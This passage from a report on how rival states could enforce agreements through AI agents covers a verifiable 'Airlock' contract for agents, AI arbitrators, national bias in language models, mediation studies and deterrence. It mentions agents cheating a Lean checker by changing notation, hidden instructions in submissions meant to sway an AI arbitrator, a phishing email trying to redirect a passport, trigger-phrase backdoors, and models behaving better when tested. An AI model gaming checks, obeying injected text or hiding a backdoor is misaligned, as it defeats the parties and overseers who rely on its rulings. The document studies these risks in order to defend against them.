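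In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent. Both sides sign a contract in a formal language that a computer can check. Its clauses must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The ratings come from an AI model whose prompt both sides fixed when they signed.

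The agent runs inside the Airlock, a closed-off environment whose code is public, and both sides use attestation to confirm that this code is running. The Airlock holds the passport and €300 in escrow, meaning that a neutral holder pays out the money only on agreed conditions. The agent can affect the outside world only through the Airlock.

1. The agent chooses an action, such as booking a room for €900.
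2. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, using the contract, a model of what the action can do, and the information the agent can see.
3. The agent, or another AI system that helps it, writes the proof.
4. A small checking program goes through the proof. If it is correct, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens and the agent receives an error message.

Let C(*s*) mean that the clauses hold in state *s*, and let D(*s*, *s*′) mean that the action, if it starts in *s*, might lead to or pass through *s*′. For every state *s* that satisfies C(*s*) and fits what the agent can see, the agent must prove that the model covers the action and that C(*s*′) holds for every *s*′ with D(*s*, *s*′). The proof therefore allows for whatever the agent cannot see and for every response in the model, even partway through the action.

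In the example, the agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a room there. The hotel has no rating, so the statement the agent must prove is false and no proof gets through. The agreed model then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and that attempt fails in the same way. The Airlock does not have to detect the agency's self-interest or the trick in the email. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that it has reached the goal. The Airlock then pays the agency €300 without asking the family. If 30 days pass first, it refunds the family.

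The agent still has more freedom than under a fixed list of permitted actions. A limit of €600 a night would keep three nights within the budget, but it would forbid one night at €900 followed by two at €500. The contract allows any such plan if the agent can prove that each step is safe.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract, whatever the agent does. The contract has exactly one of three outcomes: it never starts, the agent proves the goal and the Airlock settles, or the Airlock terminates the contract. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. They also provide a version of their results in Lean. They do not guarantee that the agent finishes its job, and they have not yet measured how often agents would find proofs in time or what resources this would take.

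### The travel contract, rewritten for the strait

Suppose A's agent steers a small patrol ship through the strait under Rule 1. Each part of the travel contract has a counterpart:

| Part of the contract | Family's trip | Passage of A's ship |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | Budget, hotel ratings, use of the passport | Distance from B's ships |
| Held by the Airlock | Passport and €300 | Controls of the engine and rudder, and a deposit from A |
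| Agreed expert | Model that rates hotels | Model that decides whether a radar contact is a ship |
| Goal | Three nights booked, visa granted | Ship has left the strait, so A gets its deposit back |
| Deadline | 30 days, then a refund | Six hours, then the Airlock stops the ship and pays B the deposit |

Two ships that are 2.1 km apart and heading towards each other at full speed comply with the distance clause in Rule 1, but can no longer stop in time. Ciliberto and colleagues describe the same problem with a cloud computing budget, where jobs keep costing money while they shut down. They require the agent to keep enough in reserve to pay for the shutdown. Ships would likewise need to keep enough distance between them to stop.

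Suppose each ship travels at up to 10 metres a second (about 20 knots) and can stop within 120 seconds, so it covers at most 1,200 metres while stopping. The clause is then

gap − A's stopping distance − B's stopping distance ≥ 2,000 metres.

At full speed, the ships have to stay 4,400 metres apart. Between the agent's actions, the Airlock reads the radar every 10 seconds, and the gap can shrink by 200 metres between readings. If a reading shows less than 4,600 metres, the Airlock stops the ship. To hold its course for a minute, the agent must prove that the gap will still be at least 4,400 metres afterwards, so it needs 5,600 metres at the start. If writing and checking the proof takes another 30 seconds, the radar reading the agent starts from must show at least 6,200 metres.

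It can also get closer by slowing down. At 5 metres a second, its stopping distance is at most 600 metres, so the ships may come within 3,800 metres of each other. A and B don't have to write a separate rule for this.

These figures depend on B's ship having a similar contract and stopping too. If B's ship were unconstrained, it could sail straight at A's stationary ship. A's Airlock could not keep the clause true, so it would not start the contract. The framework so far covers one agent under one contract, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources to a second paper.

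### Which assumptions fail between rivals

The guarantees depend on seven assumptions. A family and a travel agency can reasonably accept them, but A and B would have trouble accepting most of them.

| Assumption | Difficulty between A and B |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Small, because each side can supply a checker |
| The Airlock runs as specified | The machine's owner may alter it and forge its attestation |
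| The models cover everything that can happen | The other side looks for something they omit |
| The Airlock can keep the clauses between actions | It needs full control of the ship |
| The Airlock's records describe the world correctly | The other side can jam or fake radar signals |
| The clauses express what both sides want | Each side may draft loopholes on purpose |
| The agent acts only through the Airlock | A can act through its crew or other agents |

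The checker is the easiest part to settle. If several independent checkers must all accept a proof before the Airlock does, one sound checker is enough to keep out invalid proofs, so A and B could each bring their own. The Airlock itself also has to write the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues note that AI agents have already cheated a Lean submission system by changing the notation, which can turn a hard statement into a trivial one.

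Confinement is much harder. A's crew could take the wheel, or a second computer could run the engine. If the ship moved and the Airlock's records stayed the same, the records would no longer be accurate. If A and B tried to include in the models everything that A could do outside the Airlock, the agent could not prove any action safe and would have to stay idle.

The Airlock protects the passport by holding it, so the agent has no copy to send. To get the same protection under Rule 1, A would have to build its ships so that the engine and rudder respond only to the Airlock, which few navies would accept for a warship. Under Rule 2, A has nothing comparable to hand over to the Airlock.

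A and B would also need a host that both accept. Ciliberto and colleagues write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check the software it runs rather than the host. But A would control an Airlock on board its own ship and might forge the attestation. A neutral country could instead host the Airlock on land, or A and B could guard it there together, and the ship would receive its permissions by radio. The ship would then have to stop whenever it lost the signal, since otherwise A could escape the rules by jamming its own link. But B could then stop A's ships by jamming the link, and the host could halt all traffic in the strait, much as the Russian delegation did by withholding inspections.

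### What agent protocols and ARIA's programme offer

Agents already share standards for many kinds of interaction. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools, the Linux Foundation's Agent2Agent protocol lets them exchange messages and tasks, and Google has published a protocol for agents' payments. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that developers should build commitments into these standards while they are still taking shape. The standards make it easier for A's agent to deal with B's, but by themselves they don't withhold one side's delivery until the other side has delivered.

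ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has set aside nearly £50 million for a programme on secure coordination between AI agents. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes the aim as infrastructure for agents to make contracts "securely, programmatically, at scale, and without intermediaries". In one possible design, one component writes a protocol as if a trusted third party existed, and another replaces that party with cryptography. The two sides can then compute a joint result without showing each other their data. However, the cryptography cannot in general guarantee that both receive the result, for the same reason that two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange on their own.

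The programme's test site, the Arena, could still be useful to A and B. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes it as a physical space in Britain where AI agents will run small businesses that trade, make payments and operate machines, with a prize pool of several million pounds for the best teams. In spring 2026 ARIA offered up to £10 million for a contractor to design and build it, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA has told applicants that this is not an AI safety programme and that proposals focused too much on safety will be at a disadvantage. Competitions in the Arena could test whether a checkpoint withstands skilled attackers, but not whether it withstands an attacker that owns the building and can order the chip manufacturer to help.

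## Who decides a dispute, and whether an AI can

A checkpoint can stop some breaches before they happen, but A and B will still disagree about others. When a ship from A passed 1.4 km from a ship from B, each side said the other's ship had turned. Someone has to rule on that, and both coalitions have to accept the ruling.

### What an arbitrator has to settle

The arbitrator first decides the facts, such as whether B's ship turned and whether A's ship had lost its steering. The arbitrator then decides what the rule means, including whether lost steering excuses a breach of Rule 1 and whether both ships are in breach when only one closes the gap. The final decision is the remedy. Closing a port to A for a month, for example, may be too harsh if nobody was hurt.

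A wrong reading of the rule can do more damage than a wrong finding of fact, which normally affects one case. Treaty-following agents would treat the reading as a precedent, and a whole fleet might change its behaviour overnight.

A and B should also decide, when they write the rules, which side loses if the evidence is unclear, because an arbitrator who decided this later would in effect be choosing the winner. If B must prove a breach of Rule 2, A will nearly always win, since probes leave so little trace, but if A must prove its innocence, B can accuse it at will.

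### A tribunal between enemies

The best precedent is the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. The Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981 ended the hostage crisis and created the tribunal, mainly to decide claims over debts, broken contracts and seized property. Selby and Stewart pointed out in *Practical Aspects of Arbitrating Claims Before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (1984) that the two governments had no diplomatic relations and no immediate plan to resume them. Both writers were American officials who worked on these claims, so they described the tribunal from one side.

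Each government appoints three of the nine members, and those six choose three more from other countries. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses, so neither side can block the tribunal by rejecting every candidate. That authority was at first the head of the Dutch Supreme Court, and by 1984 it had chosen one member. Most cases go by lot to a chamber of three, with one American, one Iranian and one neutral member.

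A Dutch bank held $1 billion of the formerly frozen Iranian assets in a Security Account. Awards to private American claimants were paid from this account, so the winners did not have to collect from Iran themselves. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

Claimants filed about 3,800 claims, most of them by Americans against Iran. Many settled. Selby and Stewart report that by May 1984, 91 awards had brought American claimants $197 million, including $163 million from settlements the tribunal recorded as awards. By 1998 the total was $2.14 billion, according to *A Data Analysis of the Iran-US Claims Tribunal’s Jurisprudence*, with only $495 million of it from contested cases.

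Iran did better than its reputation as the loser suggests. The same analysis counts 145 final awards in favour of American claimants and 136 against them. Iran also won about $1 billion in claims and counterclaims, but it lost 49 of 68 decisions on disputes between the governments or on the meaning of the Accords. These numbers don't show whether the tribunal was fair, because that depends on how good the claims were.

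The governments also kept the most contentious matter away from the tribunal. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's own account of its jurisdiction, it may not hear American claims over the seizure and detention of the hostages. A and B could likewise exclude disputes that neither could accept losing.

The Iranian member Shafeiei (1983) accused colleagues, including a neutral member who had headed France's highest court, of illegal acts in his absence, and explained why he had not signed several awards. On 3 September 1984 two Iranian members assaulted Nils Mangård, another neutral member, on the tribunal's steps. Work largely stopped for several months, until Iran replaced the two Iranians.

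A former assistant to one of the American members claimed that in eighteen years no Iranian member had voted to award damages to an American. If that is right, an American could win damages only if the neutral member and the American member agreed. In an early opinion, published online by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), the American member of a chamber complained of many errors in a ruling but supported it because "at least two members must join or there can be no decision".

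The tribunal has finished the private claims but is very slow with the rest. A case Iran brought in 1996 over American sanctions and alleged covert operations was still pending when Iran reportedly filed another over recent American military operations. The new case is likely to wait for years, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*. That pace is tolerable for a dispute over an old arms contract, but too slow for disputes between ships that meet in the strait every day.

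### Five designs for an AI arbitrator

An AI arbitrator could rule on thousands of small disputes within minutes and explain how it would have ruled if one fact had been different. A and B could set one up in several ways, and each can go wrong.

The two sides could agree on one existing model and its instructions to decide disputes, then run it on hardware that both have checked. *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational*, an untested sketch whose text an AI model largely drafted, describes something similar for negotiations. Each side sends its true position in encrypted form to a model in a trusted execution environment. The model reports only whether a deal is possible and on what terms, and the system deletes everything if no deal is possible. If one model served as the court, any flaw in it would affect every case. A side with a copy of the model could also practise against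 it until it found a way to win.

A panel could copy the Claims Tribunal, with one model from each side and a neutral third. Suppose A's model always votes for A and B's always votes for B. The panel is then right only as often as the neutral model, so the other two votes add nothing. They could do harm when the dispute is about an amount, because the neutral model needs one of them for a majority and may have to bargain for it. The arbitration rules of the International Chamber of Commerce avoid this by letting the president decide alone when there is no majority. A and B would still have to find a neutral model, and most leading models come from the United States or China. The partisan models would probably be more useful as advocates than as judges.

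**A random panel.** A and B approve 20 models and draw five at random for each case after both have filed their arguments, so neither knows which models to prepare for. If each model is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But models that learned from similar data make similar mistakes. If half of each model's errors are shared by all 20, they are all wrong together in 10% of cases. A majority of five is then right only 89% of the time, and even a larger panel can't exceed 90%.

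The central verifier in Leskelä's survey is a **jointly built system** that would probably have no goals of its own. If several parties of similar ability build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. But if A's engineers are well ahead, they may be able to hide a bias in the training data that B's engineers cannot find. Leskelä thinks parties may accept such a system more readily if it only checks commitments and leaves punishment to others. They might have to pay for it only during an unstable early period, until they have made most of the valuable agreements. In a collision case, the system would also have to work out what happened, not only check commitments.

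**An AI draft and a human ruling.** In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, whose international division is the ICDR, introduced an AI arbitrator, starting with construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the ruling. Conditions are favourable because the parties share a legal system, nobody needs to question witnesses, and a court can enforce the award. Even an excellent record in these cases would therefore be weak evidence that the approach could work for a dispute between A and B.

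The human reviewer in this last design may stop checking the drafts. If a reviewer approves 500 in a row, the drafts may be excellent, or the reviewer may not be reading them. A and B could test this by slipping in a few drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer would also face the same threats and bribes as the neutral members in The Hague.

### Do models favour some countries?

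A fair arbitrator should treat an act the same way whichever side commits it. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested whether AI models do this, using 61 invented scenarios that ranged from war crimes to breaches of the law of the sea. Each scenario had two versions, identical except that the names of the aggressor and the victim were swapped. Seven models from the United States, Europe and China each answered 800 pairs of prompts, which asked them to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue for one side.

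Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair. It scored their differences from 0 to 3 in each of five respects: wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame. Two long answers always differ a little, so the researchers also used as controls fictional countries and pairs of countries without recent conflicts, such as France and Germany.

All seven models treated rival countries less evenly than they treated the controls. On the scale from 0 to 15, the gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. Much of Qwen3.5-122B's gap came from cases in which it rejected the scenario itself, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. In 22.3% of rival pairs, it rejected the scenario for only one of the two countries. An arbitrator that dismissed B's complaints as implausible but heard the same complaints from A would favour A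 without ever ruling against B.

The two Qwen models, which are Chinese, were especially uneven in scenarios that involved China. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score with rival countries, partly because it often refused to answer both versions of a scenario. Refusing both is even-handed, but it would make the model useless as an arbitrator.

The scores measure how much two answers differ, not how often the wrong side would win. The models also answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and more of it might have made them more consistent. Still, the pattern held when a second model did the scoring, and hiding the countries' names from the scorer made little difference.

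The language of a case matters too. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one about seven disputes between the United States and China. The current version covers models from 2026. Each question also had a reversed form, so that a model that agreed with everything would score zero. Each model answered both forms 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 responses.

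On a scale from −2 (for China) to +2 (for the United States), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and all leaned towards China. The American models averaged +0.12 and leaned in both directions. The gap was widest on Taiwan, at 1.50 points, and was almost zero on the role of the dollar.

Switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China, by 0.84 points on average. Switching to Portuguese moved them by only 0.12 points. Guey and colleagues suspect that the Mandarin text in the training data causes the shift, but they did not test this directly. If so, a panel of Chinese and American models would not cancel out the effect, because all its members would shift together.

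This would be awkward for a court that works in two languages, such as the Claims Tribunal, which uses English and Farsi. A and B could have the arbitrator decide every case in both languages and send the case to humans if the two rulings differ.

Instructions can matter more than names or language. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four older models neutral descriptions of historical events, each with two national views. The models could choose one view, call both wrong or call both equally correct. The table shows the results for events between the United States and China, where each percentage is based on only 42 answers.

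| Model | Chose the American view | Same, when asked to be unbiased | Called both views wrong after the country labels were swapped | Chose the Chinese view when told to be a "Chinese patriot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 83% | 43% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31% | 36% | 67% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29% | 24% | 76% | 93% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71% | 67% | 14% | 100% |

Asking the models to be unbiased changed little, but a short instruction to take China's side made them do so in nearly every case. Anyone who can edit the arbitrator's instructions can therefore decide its rulings, so both sides would have to verify the exact text the model receives.

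### Swapping names as an acceptance test

A and B could turn the method of Abboud and colleagues into a test that a model must pass before it hears any case.

1. Each side writes 500 invented incidents under Rules 1 and 2, and the other side can object to unfair ones.
2. The model rules on every incident twice, with A and B exchanged.
3. It also rules on versions with fictional names and on versions with slightly different wording. These show how often its rulings change for no good reason.
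4. Both sides repeat the test in the other language and compare the results with a pass mark that they fixed beforehand.

Suppose swapping the names changes who wins in 60 of the 1,000 incidents. If the names helped A in about 30 of those and B in the rest, the model is erratic but not partisan. Chance would typically move each count by about 4, so a split of 45 to 15 would be strong evidence of bias. Even if no ruling changed in the 1,000 incidents, the true rate of changed rulings could be as high as 0.3%.

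The test would miss any bias that does not depend on names. Suppose B has few satellites and the model accepts only satellite images as proof. B would lose most of its complaints, but the model would treat A the same way if A had few satellites, so swapping the names would not reveal the bias. A model that is equally wrong about both sides would also pass, so A and B need a separate test of accuracy, using incidents whose correct outcome they already agree on.

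Real cases also contain many clues to the parties' identities, such as coastlines, types of ship and the style of a legal argument. In the experiment by Salnikov and colleagues, three of the four models often called both views wrong when the labels did not match the content, possibly because they noticed the mismatch. A model could also identify the parties in a real dispute despite false names, or recognise the invented incidents as a test and behave better than usual.

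Finally, someone could have trained the model to favour A whenever a certain phrase appears in a submission. A thousand ordinary test incidents would almost certainly not contain that phrase, so B would have to rely on control over the training or on a random choice among models from different developers.

### What AI mediators have achieved

The evidence for AI in disputes is better when the model only makes proposals. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of participants negotiate the sale of a web domain by text chat. After some of the pairs had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence. It then proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

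Both did so in 65 of 75 pairs. The model kept the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and added terms that most participants had not thought of, such as payment dates and help with the transfer. Participants in these pairs rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for pairs without the model. Part of the difference may come from the attention participants got in an interview or from the promise of a better deal. The stakes were also small, with a bonus of up to $3.

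People would confide in the model because the price is already settled. Before then, a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it, because the seller could demand more. Afterwards, revealing the deadline can only help the model find a better arrangement. This reasoning applies less well to A and B, because the gap in A's harbour defences remains dangerous to reveal after any deal. A mediator could still help with less sensitive matters, such as trading earlier notice of exercises for wider fishing zones.

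Angry disputes are harder. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 participants each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer over a basketball jersey. An AI model always played the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human mediator without professional training, and some had no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
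|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The AI mediator did calm the sellers. Their negative emotion, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after its messages, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. Hale and Gratch note that the results might differ with two human disputants or with professional mediators.

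Neither experiment tested arbitration, in which the ruling has to bind the losing side. In mediation, either side can say no without causing harm. The many settlements at the Claims Tribunal suggest that A and B could use a mediator for most of their disputes and keep the arbitrator for the rest. The prospect of a ruling might also encourage them to settle.

### Forged evidence and rehearsed arguments

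An AI arbitrator can judge only from the files it receives, and a state can forge logs, radar tracks and video. Suppose state B accuses state A of a violation, and the arbitrator starts with even odds that A was at fault. If A was at fault, B would have a video of the violation 90% of the time. If A was not at fault, B would forge one 30% of the time. Receiving a video then raises the probability that A was at fault only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the video were signed by a jointly sealed camera and B could forge it only 1% of the time, the probability would be about 99%.

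A and B should therefore fit their ships with sealed recorders whose data neither side can alter, as Simmons proposed for seismic sensors. The agreement could also say that if a side's recorder goes missing, that side loses any point for which the recorder would have been the main evidence. Few such recorders exist for Rule 2, and a better arbitrator cannot make up for that. For example, A could plant traces of B's software on a server, and the arbitrator would have no independent record to check them against.

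A submission can also target the model directly with hidden instructions to rule for A, perhaps in white letters or in the data of an image. Filters can catch crude attempts. Rehearsal, in which A tests drafts of its argument on its own copy of the model, is harder to stop because every sentence may be accurate. If a case is close and each new draft has an independent 5% chance of tipping the ruling, testing 100 drafts gives A a 99.4% chance of finding one that works.

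Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but then B could not test it for bias. It would be better for both sides to fix their submissions by exchanging hashes, and then draw the model at random from the approved list. A could still look for arguments that work on most of the models, which would be easier because the models share training data. The arbitrator could also convert each side's claims into a plain list of facts before it rules, so that the phrasing matters less, but either side could then attack whatever does the conversion.

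### Appeals

The Claims Tribunal allows no appeal. This keeps cases from dragging on, but a state that thinks a ruling is corrupt may attack its validity instead. In 1899 arbitrators set the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, now Guyana. Half a century later, a memorandum by one of Venezuela's lawyers alleged that the arbitrators' neutral president had made a deal with the British members. The International Court of Justice heard arguments about the award's validity in May 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026).

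An AI arbitrator could leave a much better record. A and B could keep the submissions, the model's weights and the random numbers it used, so that anyone they both trust could repeat the ruling exactly. This would show that nobody had interfered with the process, though not that the ruling was right. Another copy of the same model would probably repeat any mistake, so appeals should go to people, or at least to models with a different origin.

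Human judges would be too slow while two ships are closing on each other. An AI arbitrator could issue a temporary order within seconds, such as one for both ships to stop, and decide small claims within a day. Either side could appeal a ruling to a human panel if it set a precedent or cost more than an agreed sum. The panel would need the power to reverse rulings retroactively, or a side could profit from a bad one during the appeal.

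### Why a losing state would comply

A state has reason to obey a ruling if obeying would hurt it less than the collapse of the arrangement. Suppose calm in the strait is worth 20 a year to A, and A looks five years ahead. The arrangement is then worth 100 to A, so A would pay an award of 30 but not one of 150. Each side also has to expect to win some cases, since a side that always loses has little reason to preserve the arrangement.

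Deposits make this easier, because the loser doesn't have to act. The Security Account paid American winners for years, but Iran stopped refilling it properly in the 1990s, which led to further disputes about what it owed. Iranian winners had no such account and sometimes had to pursue their awards in American courts. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return property that included a Stradivarius violin. Mondaq reported that it was unclear whether the United States had complied. A and B would do better if each made an equal deposit.

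No deposit can cover every claim. CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Iran sought $290 billion in damages from the United States after that year's war, 290 times the Security Account's opening balance. Payment of an award that large would depend on sanctions or the loser's goodwill.

A government also has to justify complying with a ruling at home, and "the machine was biased" would be an easy excuse for refusing. The studies of national bias would partly support that excuse. It would be harder for the losing government to use if its own experts had helped write the acceptance test and signed the results, and if the same arbitrator had recently ruled in its favour.

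## What follows a breach when no one stands above the parties

When an arbitrator finds that A has broken a rule, nobody can compel A to accept the penalty. Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state only if the consequences outweigh what it gains by cheating. B therefore needs a way to make A worse off, and A must expect B to use it.

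### How large the loss must be

Suppose a breach is worth *G* to A, B detects and proves it with probability *p*, and A then loses *L*. A gains *G* − *pL* on average, which is a loss if *pL* is greater than *G*.

If B samples 50 items out of 1,000 when 20 of the 1,000 are in breach, it has about a 0.64 chance of detecting the breach. If the breach is worth 10 to A, then *L*, A's loss if caught, must exceed 10/0.64, or about 15.6, to deter it. *L* includes anything A has to give back, so if B's response cancels the whole gain of 10, the extra penalty only has to exceed about 5.6.

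A response that only wipes out the gain is not enough, because *L* would then be 10 and *pL* only 6.4, so A would still come out ahead on average. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé called such responses restorative and described the cheat's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive responses go further, but they also harm the side that imposes them. Iklé expected the injured state to have to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race, and a cheat may bet that the state will be unwilling to do so.

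### When the future supplies the penalty

Losing the agreement can be enough to deter a breach. In the game for Rule 2, each side gets 3 a year while both cooperate and 1 while both defect, so the agreement is worth 2 a year to A. If there is always a 90% chance that the agreement will still matter a year later, A can expect nine more years of it (0.9/0.1), worth 18 in total, which is more than the 15.6 needed to deter the breach. If the chance is 85%, A can expect fewer than six more years, worth about 11, and A gains by breaching.

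This works only if the agreement has no known last year. In a last year, neither side would have future cooperation to lose, so both would defect. Expecting that, both would also defect the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. B also loses 2 a year by ending the agreement, so after a breach it will be tempted to forgive A. A threat of a shorter suspension is more credible, but A would lose only 6 over three years without cooperation.

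Each side must also be able to see what the other does. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theoretic analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia, found that rival AI companies need both trust and transparency to slow down together (as reported in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

Repeated dealing can't enforce the rules if a single breach could be decisive, because once A can dictate terms to B, losing B's cooperation no longer hurts A. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that superintelligence could put a state beyond the reach of any outside penalty. Its rivals would then have a reason to attack before it got that far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence based on this threat, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. But B would have to act while it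 only suspected what A was doing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much time there would be to respond to a breach. In its example, two countries pause AI development, and the one that is six months behind may secretly resume. Its payoff is 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the leader finds out in time and the race starts again. Successful cheating gains it 0.7, but timely discovery lowers its payoff by 2.2, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. If it cheated anyway, it would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, but a level of monitoring that deters a calculating rival may offer little protection against a reckless one.

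The leader's time to respond also shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive. In the example, the pause is meant to last 36 months, but monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement stays worthwhile until month 31.8, and after that the follower no longer has time to catch up before the pause ends. Equal rivals have less time to respond, because whichever cheats is ahead at once. If a head start equal to six months of full-speed progress were decisive, no agreement between them would hold at the original monitoring cost.

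Better monitoring can't help if the response to a breach is too dangerous to carry out. In the scenario behind Gan's model, an unrestrained race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would rather lose its lead than restart the race, and the follower knows this. The leader's threat to restart it becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause.

### Why most alarms can be false

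So far, B has punished only real breaches. Suppose breaches occur in 1% of periods, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of the periods without a breach. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain a breach, and the monitor flags 90 of these. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

If each period is a day, a system that retaliates at every alarm will punish an innocent side about 18 times a year. If A and B both run such a system and neither ever cheats, there is a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within a week. Each retaliation is itself a real breach, which the other side's monitor catches 90% of the time and answers with another. One false alarm therefore leads to ten acts of retaliation on average. If each takes a second, the exchange lasts ten seconds on average and ends before an officer has read the first alert.

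False alarms also weaken deterrence, because A can be punished even when it complies. If B wrongly punishes a compliant A 5% of the time, a breach raises the risk of punishment by only 0.64 − 0.05 = 0.59, so *L* has to exceed 16.9 instead of 15.6.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but an inspected country can exploit this. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers inspectors who must keep false alarms below 5%. The country can choose the arrangement that forces them to set the highest threshold, which lowers their chance of detecting a diversion.

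A second, independent monitor helps more. If an alarm counts only when both monitors raise it, they catch 81% of breaches and wrongly flag only 0.25% of clean periods, so about 77% of alarms are real. The American missile warning system used this principle during the Cold War. Satellites detected the heat of a launch, and radars then tracked the missile.

That cross-check mattered on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), reports that at about 2:26 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Within minutes, officers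 at all the posts concluded that the data were false.

A faulty chip had replaced some zeros with 2s in messages giving the number of incoming missiles. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Engineers changed the software to recognise the error. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) told the President that this change did not immediately identify a similar error three days later.

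Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences in 18 months about detections of possible threats to North America, none of which turned out to be an attack. When real attacks are that rare, almost all the alarms from even an excellent monitor are false. The senators concluded that people had prevented any irreversible reaction. However, those people were working in peacetime, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis.

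The other side may also see the reaction to a false alarm. In November 1979 data from a simulated attack entered the American warning system, and fighters took off in response. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alerts of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert with one of their own, and a defence official could only say that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

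If B is a group of states, its members can act as independent monitors by voting on whether to retaliate. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) studies such votes. The table below shows the results of its formulas for four members, each of which detects 90% of breaches and wrongly sees a breach in 5% of periods without one. The last column applies when breaches occur in 1% of periods.

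| Votes needed | Retaliates after a breach | Retaliates without a breach | Share of retaliation that is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.99% | 18.5% | 5% |
| Two | 99.6% | 1.4% | 42% |
| Three | 94.8% | 0.05% | 95% |
| Four | 65.6% | 0.0006% | 99.9% |

In Aambø's simulations of four-member coalitions, majority voting with equal votes usually gave the best balance, and leaving the decision to a single member did worst. He assumes that members judge independently, which he considers highly unlikely in practice. The extra votes add nothing if all four members rely on the same faulty sensor.

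### Penalties that equals can impose

| Penalty | How it could hurt A | Weakness | Could software impose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the same obligation | A loses B's restraint | Often only cancels A's gain, and brings back the original danger | Only if B can reverse it at once |
| Forfeiting a deposit | A loses money that a checkpoint already holds | Cannot exceed the deposit | Yes, after a ruling or agreed proof |
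| Cutting access to a shared facility | A's ships lose their clearance, for example | May disrupt B's traffic too | Yes, for a short time |
| Publishing the finding | Other states trust A less | They may not believe it or care | Signed data yes, an accusation no |
| Graduated steps with a pause | The loss grows if A persists | Too slow for a decisive breach | Only the early steps |

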